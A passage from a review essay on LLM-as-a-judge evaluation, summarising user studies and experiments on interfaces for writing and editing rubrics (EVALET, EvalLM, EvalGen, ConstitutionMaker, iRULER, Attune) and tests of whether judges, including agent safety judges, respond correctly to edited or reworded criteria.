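Even if the criteria are right, a reader may want to check whether the judge applied them sensibly. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes this easier. For each criterion, a model picks out the relevant fragments of a response, describes what each one does, and rates it positive or negative with a reason. The score is the share of fragments rated positive. In one example, a response tells a young child that T cells, a type of immune cell, shoot microscopic guns. The system describes this as personification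 under the criterion "Engagement" and as war imagery under "Age Appropriateness".

Kim and colleagues tested the display on ten people who had worked on projects with language models. Each person did two tasks, reviewing 100 short horror stories in one and 100 advertisements in the other, all written by GPT-4o-mini. They used the fragment display for one task. For the other, they saw an overall score and explanation for each text, with the relevant passages highlighted but not rated separately. They had 15 minutes per task to list problems with the texts and with the judge's evaluations, such as inconsistent verdicts or ones they disagreed with.

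Participants found an average of 3.40 problems with the evaluations when they used the fragment display and 2.30 when they used the overall one (p = 0.04), which Kim and colleagues report as a 48% increase. Participants decided for themselves what counted as a problem, so the higher count doesn't prove that they caught more real errors. With the fragment display, they found fewer problems in the texts themselves (2.70 compared with 3.60), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. They felt more confident that they could fix the problems they found (5.10 compared with 3.00 on a seven-point scale).

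The comments on trust are probably more informative than the counts. One participant said the fragment display made it "easier to verify my trust" but didn't make him trust the judge more. With the overall display, he said "I just move on" if a text scored 100% and the summary seemed sensible. Another participant ignored the summaries and explanations because he didn't trust them. Seven of the ten used the scores to decide which texts to open, even when they didn't fully understand how the judge had produced them.

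Some participants using the fragment display lost sight of a text's overall structure, and some found the number of fragments overwhelming. Participants also tried to correct the judge by rewriting the criterion or adding examples. For the advertisements, their corrections worked in 77.0% of test cases with the fragment display and 72.7% with the overall display. For the horror stories, they worked in 24.9% and 37.7%. The system sometimes picked out fragments several sentences long, so an example could include more than the participant meant to correct. Only five people used each display for each task, so these differences may not be reliable.

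Both displays used the same criterion for each task, "Horror Atmosphere" for the stories and "Emotional Effect" for the advertisements. The experiment therefore compared ways of showing how a judge applied a criterion. It didn't test whether seeing the criteria helps people do better.

### Over-trust, and errors that people can discuss

Chen and colleagues argue that rubrics make assessment transparent. But people may trust a score more because a list of reasons comes with it, whether or not the reasons are good. The evidence that seeing the criteria would mislead users of a chat assistant is indirect, because none of the studies described here compared users who saw the criteria behind its answers with users who saw only the answers.

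When Yang and colleagues' models had only the rubrics to go on, they usually favoured the ones with a harmful addition, and people might make the same mistake. The participant who moved on after seeing a score of 100% worked with language models and had been told to look for errors. The tenant, who just wants to send her email, may be even less likely to check. A long rubric probably makes this worse, because few people will check 25 verdicts on a short email. They may check the first few and assume that the rest are fine.

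Written criteria at least give people something specific to discuss. Someone who sees only a score of 67% for the wrong answer in the Canberra example can't tell what the number means. With the three criteria on the screen, she can see that the answer failed on correctness and that style counts for two thirds of the score. In a similar example from Kim and colleagues, someone asks how to stab a balloon to make it pop, and their system rated several sentences of the response as harmful. Anyone who sees which sentences were rated harmful can point out the mistake. Three of their participants also said that they could understand why the judge had reached a verdict even if they disagreed with it.

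This works for errors that readers know enough to recognise. One dietitian in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote a criterion that the woman with Crohn's disease should drink half as many ounces of fluid as she weighs in pounds. The woman could check whether an answer follows that rule, but probably not whether the rule is right for her.

Missing criteria are even harder to discuss. None of the five lay users in nutrition wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe, so they might not notice if a generated rubric lacked one. Szymanski and colleagues recommend having experts write detailed criteria before anyone looks at the answers. An operator could have experts write the diet safety criteria this way and let users edit the criteria that depend on their own lives, such as what they can afford to eat.

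## Interfaces for writing and revising criteria

An operator who lets the tenant edit her rubric needs an interface for it. The interface could list the criteria with a text box beside each one, show her some drafts and write the criteria from her reactions, or have a model review her rubric and suggest improvements. Researchers have built and tested versions of all three, most of them for developers who wanted to improve a prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to do a task.

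### Rewording a criterion and checking the new verdicts

*EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) connects a criteria editor to a judge. (It predates Evalet, the display that rates fragments of a response.) The developer writes two versions of a prompt and runs both on sample inputs. She writes criteria, each with a name and a description, or adapts them from a built-in dictionary of criteria from published research. For each criterion, GPT-4 marks both outputs out of ten, explains the marks and highlights the relevant passages. A review tool suggests rewording vague criteria, merging those that overlap and splitting those that are too broad. For one participant, who was judging science explanations for children, the tool split "Engagingness" into "Simplicity" and "Creativity".

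Kim and colleagues illustrate an edit with an imaginary developer who has a criterion called "Language Simplicity". She reads the judge's explanations and finds that it is also assessing how complex the sentences are, although she cares only about the words, so she changes the criterion to "Simple Vocabulary". The edit works only if the judge assesses just what the criterion describes. Two annotators checked 194 of GPT-4's explanations and found that about one in six considered something outside the criterion, often how detailed the two outputs were.

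The review tool's suggestions may slightly improve GPT-4's judgments. On 19 writing and role-playing requests, GPT-4 agreed with people's choices 63.9% of the time when it used general criteria and 71.3% after the tool split and refined them. But it agreed with them 69.9% of the time when it simply chose the better response overall, so with this few requests the refined criteria had no clear advantage over no criteria.

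The user study had 12 participants who had experience writing prompts. Each spent 35 minutes writing a prompt for explaining science to young children and 35 minutes writing one for suggesting angles on a news story. They used the full system for one task. For the other, they used the same interface without the judge and the review tool, so they had to compare the outputs themselves.

| Average per participant | With judge and review tool | Without |
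|---|---|---|
| Outputs evaluated | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| Versions of the prompt tested | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Changes made to criteria | 22.7 | 13.3 |
| Clarity of their own criteria (1–7) | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Satisfaction with the final prompt (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.2 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. Kim and colleagues report that participants tested 59% fewer versions of their prompts, but 5.0 is 59% of 8.4, so the reduction was about 41%.

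People therefore revised their criteria more and found the result clearer, with less effort. It isn't known whether their prompts were any better. Kim and colleagues chose not to have outsiders judge the prompts, because participants had set their own goals and outsiders might have valued different things.

Participants had used the tool's model-generated suggestions to revise 78.6% of their final criteria. Several said the suggestions included things they hadn't thought of. But the only participant who preferred the manual version said she kept worrying about the judge's evaluations and mostly worked from its feedback instead of her own ideas. Others trusted the judge more than themselves, partly because they hadn't read the outputs in full. Such users might change a criterion to match the judge's evaluation even when the evaluation was wrong.

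Other tools let developers edit more than the wording. *CoPrompter* (2024) describes a system that breaks the guidelines in a prompt into questions. Developers can edit each question, its expected answer, and a tag that marks it as part of the main task, a subtask or formatting. EvalAssist, described in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), can show people an output without its prompt while they write criteria. This helps researchers study whether the criteria work for prompts those people haven't seen. According to *EvalAssist* (2025), developers can also start from a catalogue of ready-made criteria, save a criterion with the outputs they tried it on, and then apply it to a larger dataset.

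The catalogues and dictionaries exist because people find it hard to write criteria from scratch. *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports interviews with eight domain experts about EvaluLLM, a design for a judge that users can customise. The experts needed help to develop criteria that would make the judge match their preferences. Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built *MetricMate*, an interactive tool for generating criteria, because users often struggle to put their criteria into words. They add that people's criteria change over time. Even EvalLM's participants, who were used to writing prompts, took most of their criteria from the dictionary. They adapted about three quarters of those criteria to the task with the review tool, compared with 17% without it.

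### Grading outputs while the system proposes criteria

Rewording a criterion doesn't help much if the judge goes on applying it differently from the person who wrote it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen so that developers could compare automatic verdicts with their own grades. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and proposes yes-or-no criteria. The developer can edit, delete or add criteria, and decides whether ordinary code or a language model should check each one.
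2. GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion, called assertions. An assertion is either a short Python function or a set of instructions for a judge, and it passes or fails each output.
3. While the system runs the assertions, the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. For each criterion, the system keeps the assertion that best matches the grades. It then displays a report card of how well the chosen assertions match.

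Developers can also choose to grade at least five outputs before they see any proposed criteria.

The system measures the match with two numbers. Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that fail the check. The false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that fail it. They combine into one score:

alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

Alignment is the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F, so it is low if either is low. An assertion that fails every output catches all the bad ones, so C is 1, but it also fails all the good ones, so F is 1 and the alignment is 0.

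Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human input. They used 100 product descriptions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and judged 49 bad. SPADE produced nine assertions, which caught 49% of the bad descriptions. EvalGen, using criteria the researchers had chosen and only 16 of their grades, produced four assertions, which caught 73%. Both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions, so EvalGen's alignment was 0.66 and SPADE's was 0.54. On a second set of outputs, which extracted information from doctors' calls with patients, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs, EvalGen with three assertions and SPADE with five. Having a person choose the criteria therefore gave a shorter list on both sets and a more accurate one on the product descriptions, but the researchers had graded every output themselves, so they probably knew which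 faults to look for.

The researchers then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. All nine had built products or company systems with language models. They were asked to check GPT-3.5 Turbo's work on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things, excluding hashtags, and describe each in a sentence. The study did not compare EvalGen with another tool.

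Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the proposed criteria matched what they wanted. They usually deleted a few and added one or two of their own. They were less happy with how the system applied the criteria. On a scale of 1 to 7, their ratings of how well the assertions matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

Hashtags caused some of the trouble. One participant thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all. Another wanted Nike listed, but without the "#". EvalGen gave both a function that looked for the "#" character, which suited only the second. More grades wouldn't have helped the first participant, because every candidate assertion had the same fault. A more exact criterion might have helped, but this participant only realized what they meant after grading several outputs.

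Participants also found a single thumbs up or down too crude. EvalGen treats an output with a thumbs up as meeting every criterion, but a thumbs down doesn't show which criterion the output failed. Four participants wanted to grade each criterion separately.

### Why people change their criteria after seeing outputs

Shankar and colleagues call this change of mind "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but discover many of their criteria by grading. Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new kind of mistake, but EvalGen required them to finish grading and start again first. Others changed what an existing criterion meant. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. One of the two also twice gave a bad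 grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

Nine people doing one task is a small sample, but other studies report similar behavior. Before building EvalLM, Kim and colleagues interviewed prompt writers, who described adding criteria as they noticed unexpected flaws. The dietitians, teachers and lay users in Szymanski and colleagues' study also added criteria after reading sample answers. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, since a new kind of output can always prompt a new criterion. Their sessions were too short to test this, and for a routine task most of the drift might well happen within the first few dozen outputs.

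Criteria drift is a problem for any interface that asks people to approve a rubric before they have seen an output. The tenant might approve "is polite", then get a draft that apologises three times for bothering the landlord and realise that she wanted the email to be firm as well. If the system treats her approval as final, the judge will keep giving apologetic drafts full marks for politeness, and an operator who checked the records would see that she had agreed to the criterion.

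It would be safer to show the tenant the rubric beside one or two drafts, let her change it after reading them, and then re-score those drafts. One EvalGen participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. That is reasonable for a developer whose prompt will process thousands of tweets, but the tenant wants to send one email. Her criteria are more likely to drift between this email and the next, so saved preferences should be easy to reopen.

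Showing outputs first has a drawback too. The participants who decided that "most" was enough may have realised their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what GPT-3.5 Turbo could do. The study can't separate these explanations, and the difference would matter a lot for a criterion about diet safety. This is another reason to have experts write such criteria in advance, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend. For criteria that users revise, an interface that kept the old wording would make relaxed rules easier to notice.

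### Turning praise and complaints into rules

In *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023), the user chats with a bot she is designing and reacts to its replies. A model turns her reactions into rules called principles, so she doesn't have to write criteria in advance. A principle is worded much like a criterion, but the system adds it to the bot's prompt instead of giving it to a judge for scoring. It is supposed to change the next reply directly.

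In an earlier workshop, eight professionals had tried to write principles without this help. They found that they first had to work out what they disliked about a reply and then had to phrase it as an instruction, and both were difficult. ConstitutionMaker therefore shows three possible replies at each turn and offers three ways to respond to any of them:

- **Praise:** The model suggests three reasons why the reply is good. The user picks one or writes her own, and the model turns it into a principle.
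- **Critique:** This works the same way with reasons why the reply is bad. The bot then writes new replies that take the principle into account.
- **Rewrite:** The user edits the reply herself. The model works out how the two versions differ and writes a principle from the difference.

One participant told a holiday-planning bot about a week-long trip to Japan, and the bot immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She complained that this didn't take the user's interests into account. The resulting principle was that when a user mentions a location, the bot should ask about their interests before giving an itinerary. The principle is more useful to the bot than her complaint because it specifies what to do and when. She could also edit the principle and rewind the conversation to see whether the bot behaved differently.

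The model has to guess how widely each reaction should apply. Another participant had told the bot that she was travelling with two young children. When she asked about hikes, only one of the three replies mentioned that a hike was suitable for them, so she praised that reply. The model turned her praise into a principle that recommendations should consider what the user has said earlier. This is much broader than her reason for liking the reply, which is probably an improvement here. But if the tenant removed the bullet points from one email, a similar system might ban bullet points from everything she writes. She would need to check how widely the rule applies as well as whether it describes her edit.

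The study had 14 participants from a large technology company, all of whom had written at least a few prompts. Each spent 20 minutes with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes with a version without the features under test. That version showed one reply at a time, and participants had to write their own principles, although they could still rewind the conversation. They wrote principles for a holiday bot with one version and a meal-planning bot with the other.

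Twelve of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker. On seven-point scales, they rated it higher than working without it for writing rules that guided the bot effectively (5.79 versus 4.00) and for turning their feedback into rules easily (5.86 versus 3.93), and they found it less mentally demanding (3.00 versus 5.21). They wrote an average of 6.78 rules with it and 4.42 without it, but the researchers had encouraged them to aim for ten each time, so the count partly measures how easily they could reach a target.

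Because the ablated version lacked both the extra replies and the feedback options, the study can't separate their effects. The extra replies probably helped. The participant with the young children said that with only one reply, she sometimes didn't know what she was missing. People who used the ablated version mostly wrote principles when something had gone wrong, while those who could compare replies also wrote them to encourage things they liked.

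The model's suggested reasons strongly influenced the principles participants wrote with ConstitutionMaker. Of the 95 principles, 40 came from praise, and for 37 of those the participant had picked one of the model's reasons. Another 28 came from critiques, and for 20 of those the participant had written the reason. People usually seem able to say what annoys them, but content to accept a model's explanation of why they like something. Participants who picked a suggested reason may have recognised it as their own or settled for the most plausible one.

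Some principles were still hard to use. With the ablated version, participants tended to write vague principles, such as one telling the bot to be aware of the user's dietary preferences. With ConstitutionMaker, principles were sometimes too specific, though this happened less often. Principles also conflicted with each other in both versions.

### Getting feedback on the rubric itself

A model can also assess how well a rubric is written. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and also uses the rubric to assess a piece of writing. An iRULER rubric is a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each level of quality, and every cell describes writing at that level. The score is a weighted sum, as before, but the weights add up to 100 and each criterion contributes its weight times the level reached, divided by the number of levels. With five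 levels and weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, an essay that reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 scores 56. The lowest possible score is 20, because an essay at the lowest level still gets a fifth of each weight.

The writer can click a cell to see why the essay got that level or why it didn't get a higher one. She can also ask for an example of how to reach a higher level, and the system suggests edits that she can accept or reject one at a time.

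For the rubric itself, the system offers the same explanations, based on a "rubric of rubrics". This has three criteria with four levels each, covering whether the rubric's criteria suit the task (Criteria Alignment), whether its levels are clearly different (Level Distinction) and how well its descriptions are written (Descriptive Language). When a user asks how to improve her rubric, the model writes a complete replacement, which she can adopt with one click. This kind of review could find a vague description or a missing aspect of the task, but like a rubric generator, it couldn't take account of the tenant's phone call with her landlord.

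Bai and colleagues ran two controlled experiments, mostly with university students, that each compared three groups. The first group saw an overall score and a general comment, the second saw a read-only rubric with a score for each criterion, and the third used iRULER. The first two groups could ask a chatbot for suggested revisions.

In the writing experiment, 48 people (16 per group) revised argumentative essays that initially scored about 60 out of 100. The rubric was adapted from a published one for English learners, and editing it wasn't part of the task. In the rubric experiment, 36 people (12 per group) wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media adverts and one for student speeches. GPT-4.1 scored the results twice, once with a rubric and once with only an overall judgement.

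| Average result | Comment only | Read-only rubric | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay improvement, scored with the rubric | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Essay improvement, overall judgement | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
| Helpfulness when revising essays (−3 to 3) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Quality of finished rubric, scored with the rubric of rubrics | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| Quality of finished rubric, overall judgement | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.1 |
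| Helpfulness when writing rubrics (−3 to 3) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The iRULER group's essays improved significantly more than the comment-only group's on both scores, but significantly more than the read-only group's only on the overall judgement. Some of the improvement was probably GPT-4.1's own writing, since participants could accept its edits. GPT-4.1 also scored the essays, but two experienced English tutors marked half of them, and their totals agreed closely with the rubric-based scores (a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

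Participants also revised one essay without AI help before the main task and another afterwards. The iRULER group improved the second essay by 9.7 points more than the first, compared with 6.3 for the read-only group and 4.2 for the comment-only group. This is better evidence that they had learned something about revising. However, it supports explaining a rubric to users, and the participants worked with criteria someone else had written.

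The rubric experiment is closer to what the tenant would be doing, but its results are harder to interpret. The iRULER group's rubrics scored significantly higher than the others, by about six points. However, the rubric-based score used the same rubric of rubrics that had guided the group's revisions, and participants could adopt replacements that the model had written to score well on it. The tutors marked only essays, so no human expert checked these rubrics. The experiment also didn't use them to score any adverts or speeches. A higher score therefore shows that a rubric was closer to what GPT-4.1 rates as good, and such a rubric could still lead to the wrong choice of advert.

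iRULER's interface gave people many more things to click and explained the scores much better, but neither experiment found a significant difference in participants' sense of control. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that people found iRULER more controllable.

In a smaller study without a comparison group, six volunteers wrote a rubric, used it to revise some writing and went back to change the rubric. They did this an average of 1.9 times before they were satisfied. One participant noticed that the "Organization" criterion was also leading the system to edit grammar, and narrowed it to structure. The problem would have been hard to spot by reading the rubric alone. Another participant found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time, and said it felt like "my brain was splitting in two".

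### What the studies measured, and who took part

These studies mostly measured how people felt about the tools, how much effort they put in and, for iRULER, how a model scored their work. They didn't test steerability systematically, which would mean changing one criterion, running the system on new inputs and counting how often the verdicts or the writing changed as the user wanted. ConstitutionMaker came fairly close, because participants could rewind a conversation after adding a principle. They thought the bot followed the principles better with the full tool than with the ablated version, but Petridis and colleagues report this impression without a count.

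The models are also old, apart from iRULER's GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. EvalLM used versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from June 2023, EvalGen used models from the same two families, and ConstitutionMaker used an unnamed model from 2023 or earlier. Newer models would probably write better assertions and follow a criterion's wording more closely. They would still have trouble applying the rule about hashtags, by which two participants meant different things, unless the system prompted each participant to clarify it. Criteria drift should also persist, because it comes from people learning what they want.

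Developers and ordinary users differ most in how much work an edit is worth. A developer who spends half an hour on a criterion can apply it to thousands of outputs, while the tenant would spend that time on one email she could have written herself in ten minutes. EvalGen's participants volunteered after seeing a post about the problem of checking automatic judges, so they were probably unusually willing to grade outputs and read report cards. The students in the iRULER experiments are more like ordinary users, but most already knew something about rubrics, and they took part in organised research sessions with a tutorial.

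The tenant would probably also find it hard to put a preference into words, since even people who write prompts for a living did. Choosing between two drafts or picking a reason from a short list would be much easier for her than writing a criterion. But the model would then choose more of the wording, so she would need to see the resulting rule and be able to undo it.

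## Whether an edited criterion changes the score

Suppose the tenant changes "is polite" to "is firm" because the first draft contained three apologies. Her edit works only if the judge applies the new wording as she meant it. If she changes what a criterion means, the verdicts should change for the drafts affected. Rewording "is polite" as "is courteous" should not change any verdicts, because the meaning is the same.

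To find out whether editing works, we need to test both that the score changes when an edit changes a criterion's meaning and that it stays the same when an edit only rewords the criterion. A judge that ignored the rubric would pass the second test, and one that gave random verdicts would often seem to pass the first.

### Reversing a criterion

The simplest way to change a criterion's meaning is to reverse it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using answers from two small models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another small model, Mistral-7B, reversed the physicians' criteria, and the researchers checked its rewrites by hand. The judge then assessed the same answer under the original and reversed criteria.

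The verdict flipped in 16.8% of pairs for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. A second experiment changed the answer instead of the criterion. Mistral wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, and the judge told them apart in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

The only judge in these experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 with about 7 billion parameters. Rezaei and colleagues used the same model as a policy that needed training. The second experiment suggests that it could barely apply the criteria. Random verdicts would be right for both responses in 25% of pairs, wrong for both in 25% and the same for both in 50%. Qwen got both right in 37.7%, got both wrong in 17.8% and gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4%. (The paper reports the last figure as 39.6%, but its own counts give 219 of 493.) About 60% of Qwen's individual verdicts were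 correct, assuming that Mistral's responses did what they were supposed to.

The low flip rates for reversed criteria may also be partly due to answers that really do fail both versions. For Gemma's answers, the judge ruled "violated" under both versions in 82.4% of pairs and "satisfied" under both in only 0.8%. If a criterion requires advice to take a medicine with food, and the reversed one requires advice to take it on an empty stomach, an answer that never mentions food fails both. But if the reversed criterion only says that the answer shouldn't recommend taking it with food, the same answer should pass. Qwen may also have been inclined to answer "violated" whatever the criterion was. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

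The tenant's result would be ambiguous in the same way, because a good email could be both polite and firm. If the verdict stays the same after her edit, the judge may not have applied the change, or the draft may meet both criteria.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, where guessing would give 50%. They see this as a sign that the wording of a criterion influences the verdict, but accept that the result could also be explained by some criteria being harder to meet than others. For example, almost every email to a landlord is polite and very few cite housing law, so anyone could predict many of those verdicts without seeing an email. The researchers ran the reversal experiments because of this possibility.

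### Loosening a policy

Newer judges seem to follow changes in meaning much better. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent acted safely by comparing a record of its actions with a written safety policy. The policy works like a static rubric with six criteria, and an agent that breaks any of them counts as unsafe.

The researchers wrote a strict and a lenient version of this policy. Under the strict version, sharing a user's data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that recipient. Under the lenient one, it is unsafe only if clear evidence shows that the user hadn't authorised the recipient or that sharing causes significant harm. A judge should also choose "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict version, and favour "safe" in borderline cases under the lenient one. Each judge ruled on 200 records under both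 versions.

| Judge | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Directional ratio | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 0 | 1.000 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 0 | 1.000 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 0 | 1.000 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 122 | 1 | 0.992 | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 141 | 0 | 1.000 | 70.5% |

The directional ratio is the share of changed verdicts that moved the expected way:

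directional ratio = (unsafe to safe) / (unsafe to safe + safe to unsafe)

It doesn't measure how often verdicts changed. A judge that changed one verdict out of 200, in the right direction, would also score 1.000. The last column shows the frequency, which ranges from 32.0% to 70.5%.

It's hard to say how often a judge should change its verdicts. In Weng and colleagues' main sample from the same dataset, human annotators' strict and lenient labels differed for half the records. If these 200 records had a similar mix, a perfect judge would have changed about half its verdicts. DeepSeek would then have changed too many and Claude Haiku too few, even though both have perfect ratios.

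These results don't conflict with those from Qwen. The ratio of 0.99 measures direction and the flip rate of 16.8% measures frequency, so they can't be compared directly. The frequencies to compare are 32.0–70.5% for the safety judges and 16.8–32.2% for Qwen. Even these have different targets, because an exact reversal should flip every verdict, while a looser policy should flip only the borderline ones.

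The safety judges also received a much bigger edit. All six criteria changed at once, and the policy included instructions for cases of doubt, whereas the tenant would usually change a few words in one criterion. Neither study tested a current judge on a single reversed criterion, which would be closer to her situation.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy in ways that should have made no difference. They changed active sentences to passive, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators all had to agree that each rewording kept the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and level of risk.

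A judge's verdict can change between two runs on the same policy, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened. The table gives the remaining effect in percentage points. A negative number means verdicts changed less often after the rewording than on a repeat run. The last column shows the effect of an edit that changes the policy's meaning, from "must not" to "should avoid".

| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first | Softer wording |
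|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

Averaged over the three equivalent rewordings, the effect was statistically significant for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. (Gemini's figure was 10.4%, although the abstract gives 9.1% as the highest.) GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, showed no effect.

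Some of the rewordings may not be as equivalent as the annotators thought. In one published example of a synonym, "authorization" becomes "consent". The law might authorize a hospital to share a record without the patient's consent, so a careful judge could reach different verdicts on the two wordings.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". This fits small edits better than the wholesale loosening of the policy, which changed at least 32% of verdicts, compared with 10.4 extra points for the worst rewording. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" had about as much effect as moving the exceptions, except with DeepSeek, where it had much less. A small effect may be correct, since clear cases shouldn't change when a rule becomes slightly softer. But if a few verdicts did change, a user couldn't tell whether the judge had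 responded to the new meaning or only the new wording.

The researchers also report that 18% to 43% of each original judge's flips were "unreasonable", meaning they happened on clear cases under an equivalent rewording. Rewording did not cause all of these flips, because some would have happened on a repeat run. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 31%, even though rewording caused it no extra flips. Random flips would give roughly 30%, because half of the records with the relevant labels were clear and three of the five kinds of rewording were equivalent.

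Adding irrelevant information to the policy, such as a version number and a note about its last review, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. An interface that records who edited a criterion and when should therefore probably not include that record in what the judge reads. Among the four original judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording in the first test but the most affected when the researchers repeated the test with a different policy, so operators need to test the judge with their own rubric.

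### Compiling edits into constraints

A system can enforce some edits itself and rely less on how the judge reads them. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which scores a whole collection of texts, such as patient notes or student essays, and turns users' edits into mathematical conditions on the scores.

Before building it, they watched 12 people with experience of using models as evaluators correct scores through a chat. After each message, the system rewrote the scoring prompt and scored everything again. One participant wanted a local change, but the system re-scored every record. Another expected a broad change, but it affected very few job candidates. A third got a different spread of scores from the same prompt. One participant wanted to set a fixed rule that no essay under 5,000 characters could score above 5.

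Attune produces its first scores without any rubric from the user:

1. GPT-4.1 compares pairs of records. For each pair, it picks the one that should score higher or declares a tie, and gives its reasons.
2. The model merges those reasons into a list of criteria, each with a yes-or-no answer or a whole number. It then fills in a table with the value of every criterion for every record.
3. An integer program, a standard method for finding the best whole-number solution under a set of conditions, turns the comparisons into scores.
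4. The system looks for criteria that are common among records with a given score and rarer elsewhere, and displays them as rules. A rule might describe the patients in one group as having slow capillary refill (a sign of poor circulation) and an altered mental state.

The integer program is needed because the comparisons can contradict each other. The model might place patient A above B, B above C, and C above A, and no set of scores satisfies all three. The program therefore minimises

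Σₖ wₖ · vₖ

Here vₖ is 1 if the scores contradict comparison k and 0 if they respect it. The penalty wₖ is 2 for a tie and 1 for a win. If A beat B in comparison k, their scores must satisfy

s(A) − s(B) ≥ 1 − M · vₖ

where M is the number of points on the scale. On a scale of 1 to 4, M is 4. When vₖ is 0, A has to score at least one point more than B. When vₖ is 1, the right-hand side is −3, which any two scores satisfy, so the program can ignore the comparison at the cost of the penalty.

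User edits enter this calculation in different ways.

| Edit | What the system does with it |
|---|---|
| Give a record a particular score | Fixes the score (hard constraint) |
| Limit a record to a range of scores | Excludes all other scores (hard constraint) |
| Change the score attached to a rule | Fixes the score of every record that matches the rule (hard constraint) |
| Choose how many records should get each score | Adds a penalty for every record above or below the target (soft constraint) |
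| Add a criterion | Adds its value for every record to the table |
| Remove a criterion | Deletes it, along with the comparisons whose reasons mentioned it |

The program must satisfy a hard constraint regardless of the comparisons, but it can miss a soft one if meeting it would make the result too much worse elsewhere.

In the researchers' main example, a clinician is scoring patients from a simulated disaster, with 4 as the most severe. She tells the chat assistant that only unresponsive patients should get a 4. The assistant turns this into two instructions and shows her the plan for approval:

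- If "Unresponsive" is true for a patient, the score is 4.
- If "Unresponsive" is false, the score is between 1 and 3.

Suppose patient P is unresponsive, Q is responsive but bleeding heavily, and R has a broken arm. The model placed Q above P and both above R, so Q scores 4, P scores 3 and R scores 2. After the edit, P must score 4 and Q can't score more than 3. The program has to violate the comparison that placed Q above P, which adds a penalty of 1, but it can still satisfy the other two, for example by giving Q a 3 and leaving R at 2. The constraint guarantees that P's score changes, whereas a judge with a new prompt might not have changed it.

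The guarantee covers only how the program uses the table. If GPT-4.1 wrongly marked P as responsive, the edit would prevent P from scoring 4, even if other evidence showed that P was severely ill. Attune still depends on a model's reading of each record, but the user can inspect that reading one value at a time. An edit can also change the scores of patients it doesn't cover, because the program searches for a new best fit. In another example, when the clinician drags one patient with breathing trouble from 1 to 3, two similar patients also move up, which she presumably wants.

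In the published algorithm, adding a criterion doesn't change the scores by itself. It extends the table, but the scores depend on the comparisons and constraints, which stay the same. A teacher who added "has an opening hook" could see which essays have one, but their scores wouldn't change until she also made a rule about it. In a weighted rubric, a new criterion normally affects the score immediately.

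### How accurate Attune's scores were

Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with GEPA, a method that automatically improves a scoring prompt. They used 86 patient records, 500 essays and 500 products that a shop might show someone searching for an upholstered bed. Both systems received the same information in each test. The table shows the share of each system's scores that exactly matched the expert scores.

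| Information supplied | Patients: prompt | Patients: Attune | Essays: prompt | Essays: Attune | Products: prompt | Products: Attune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| One example per score | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
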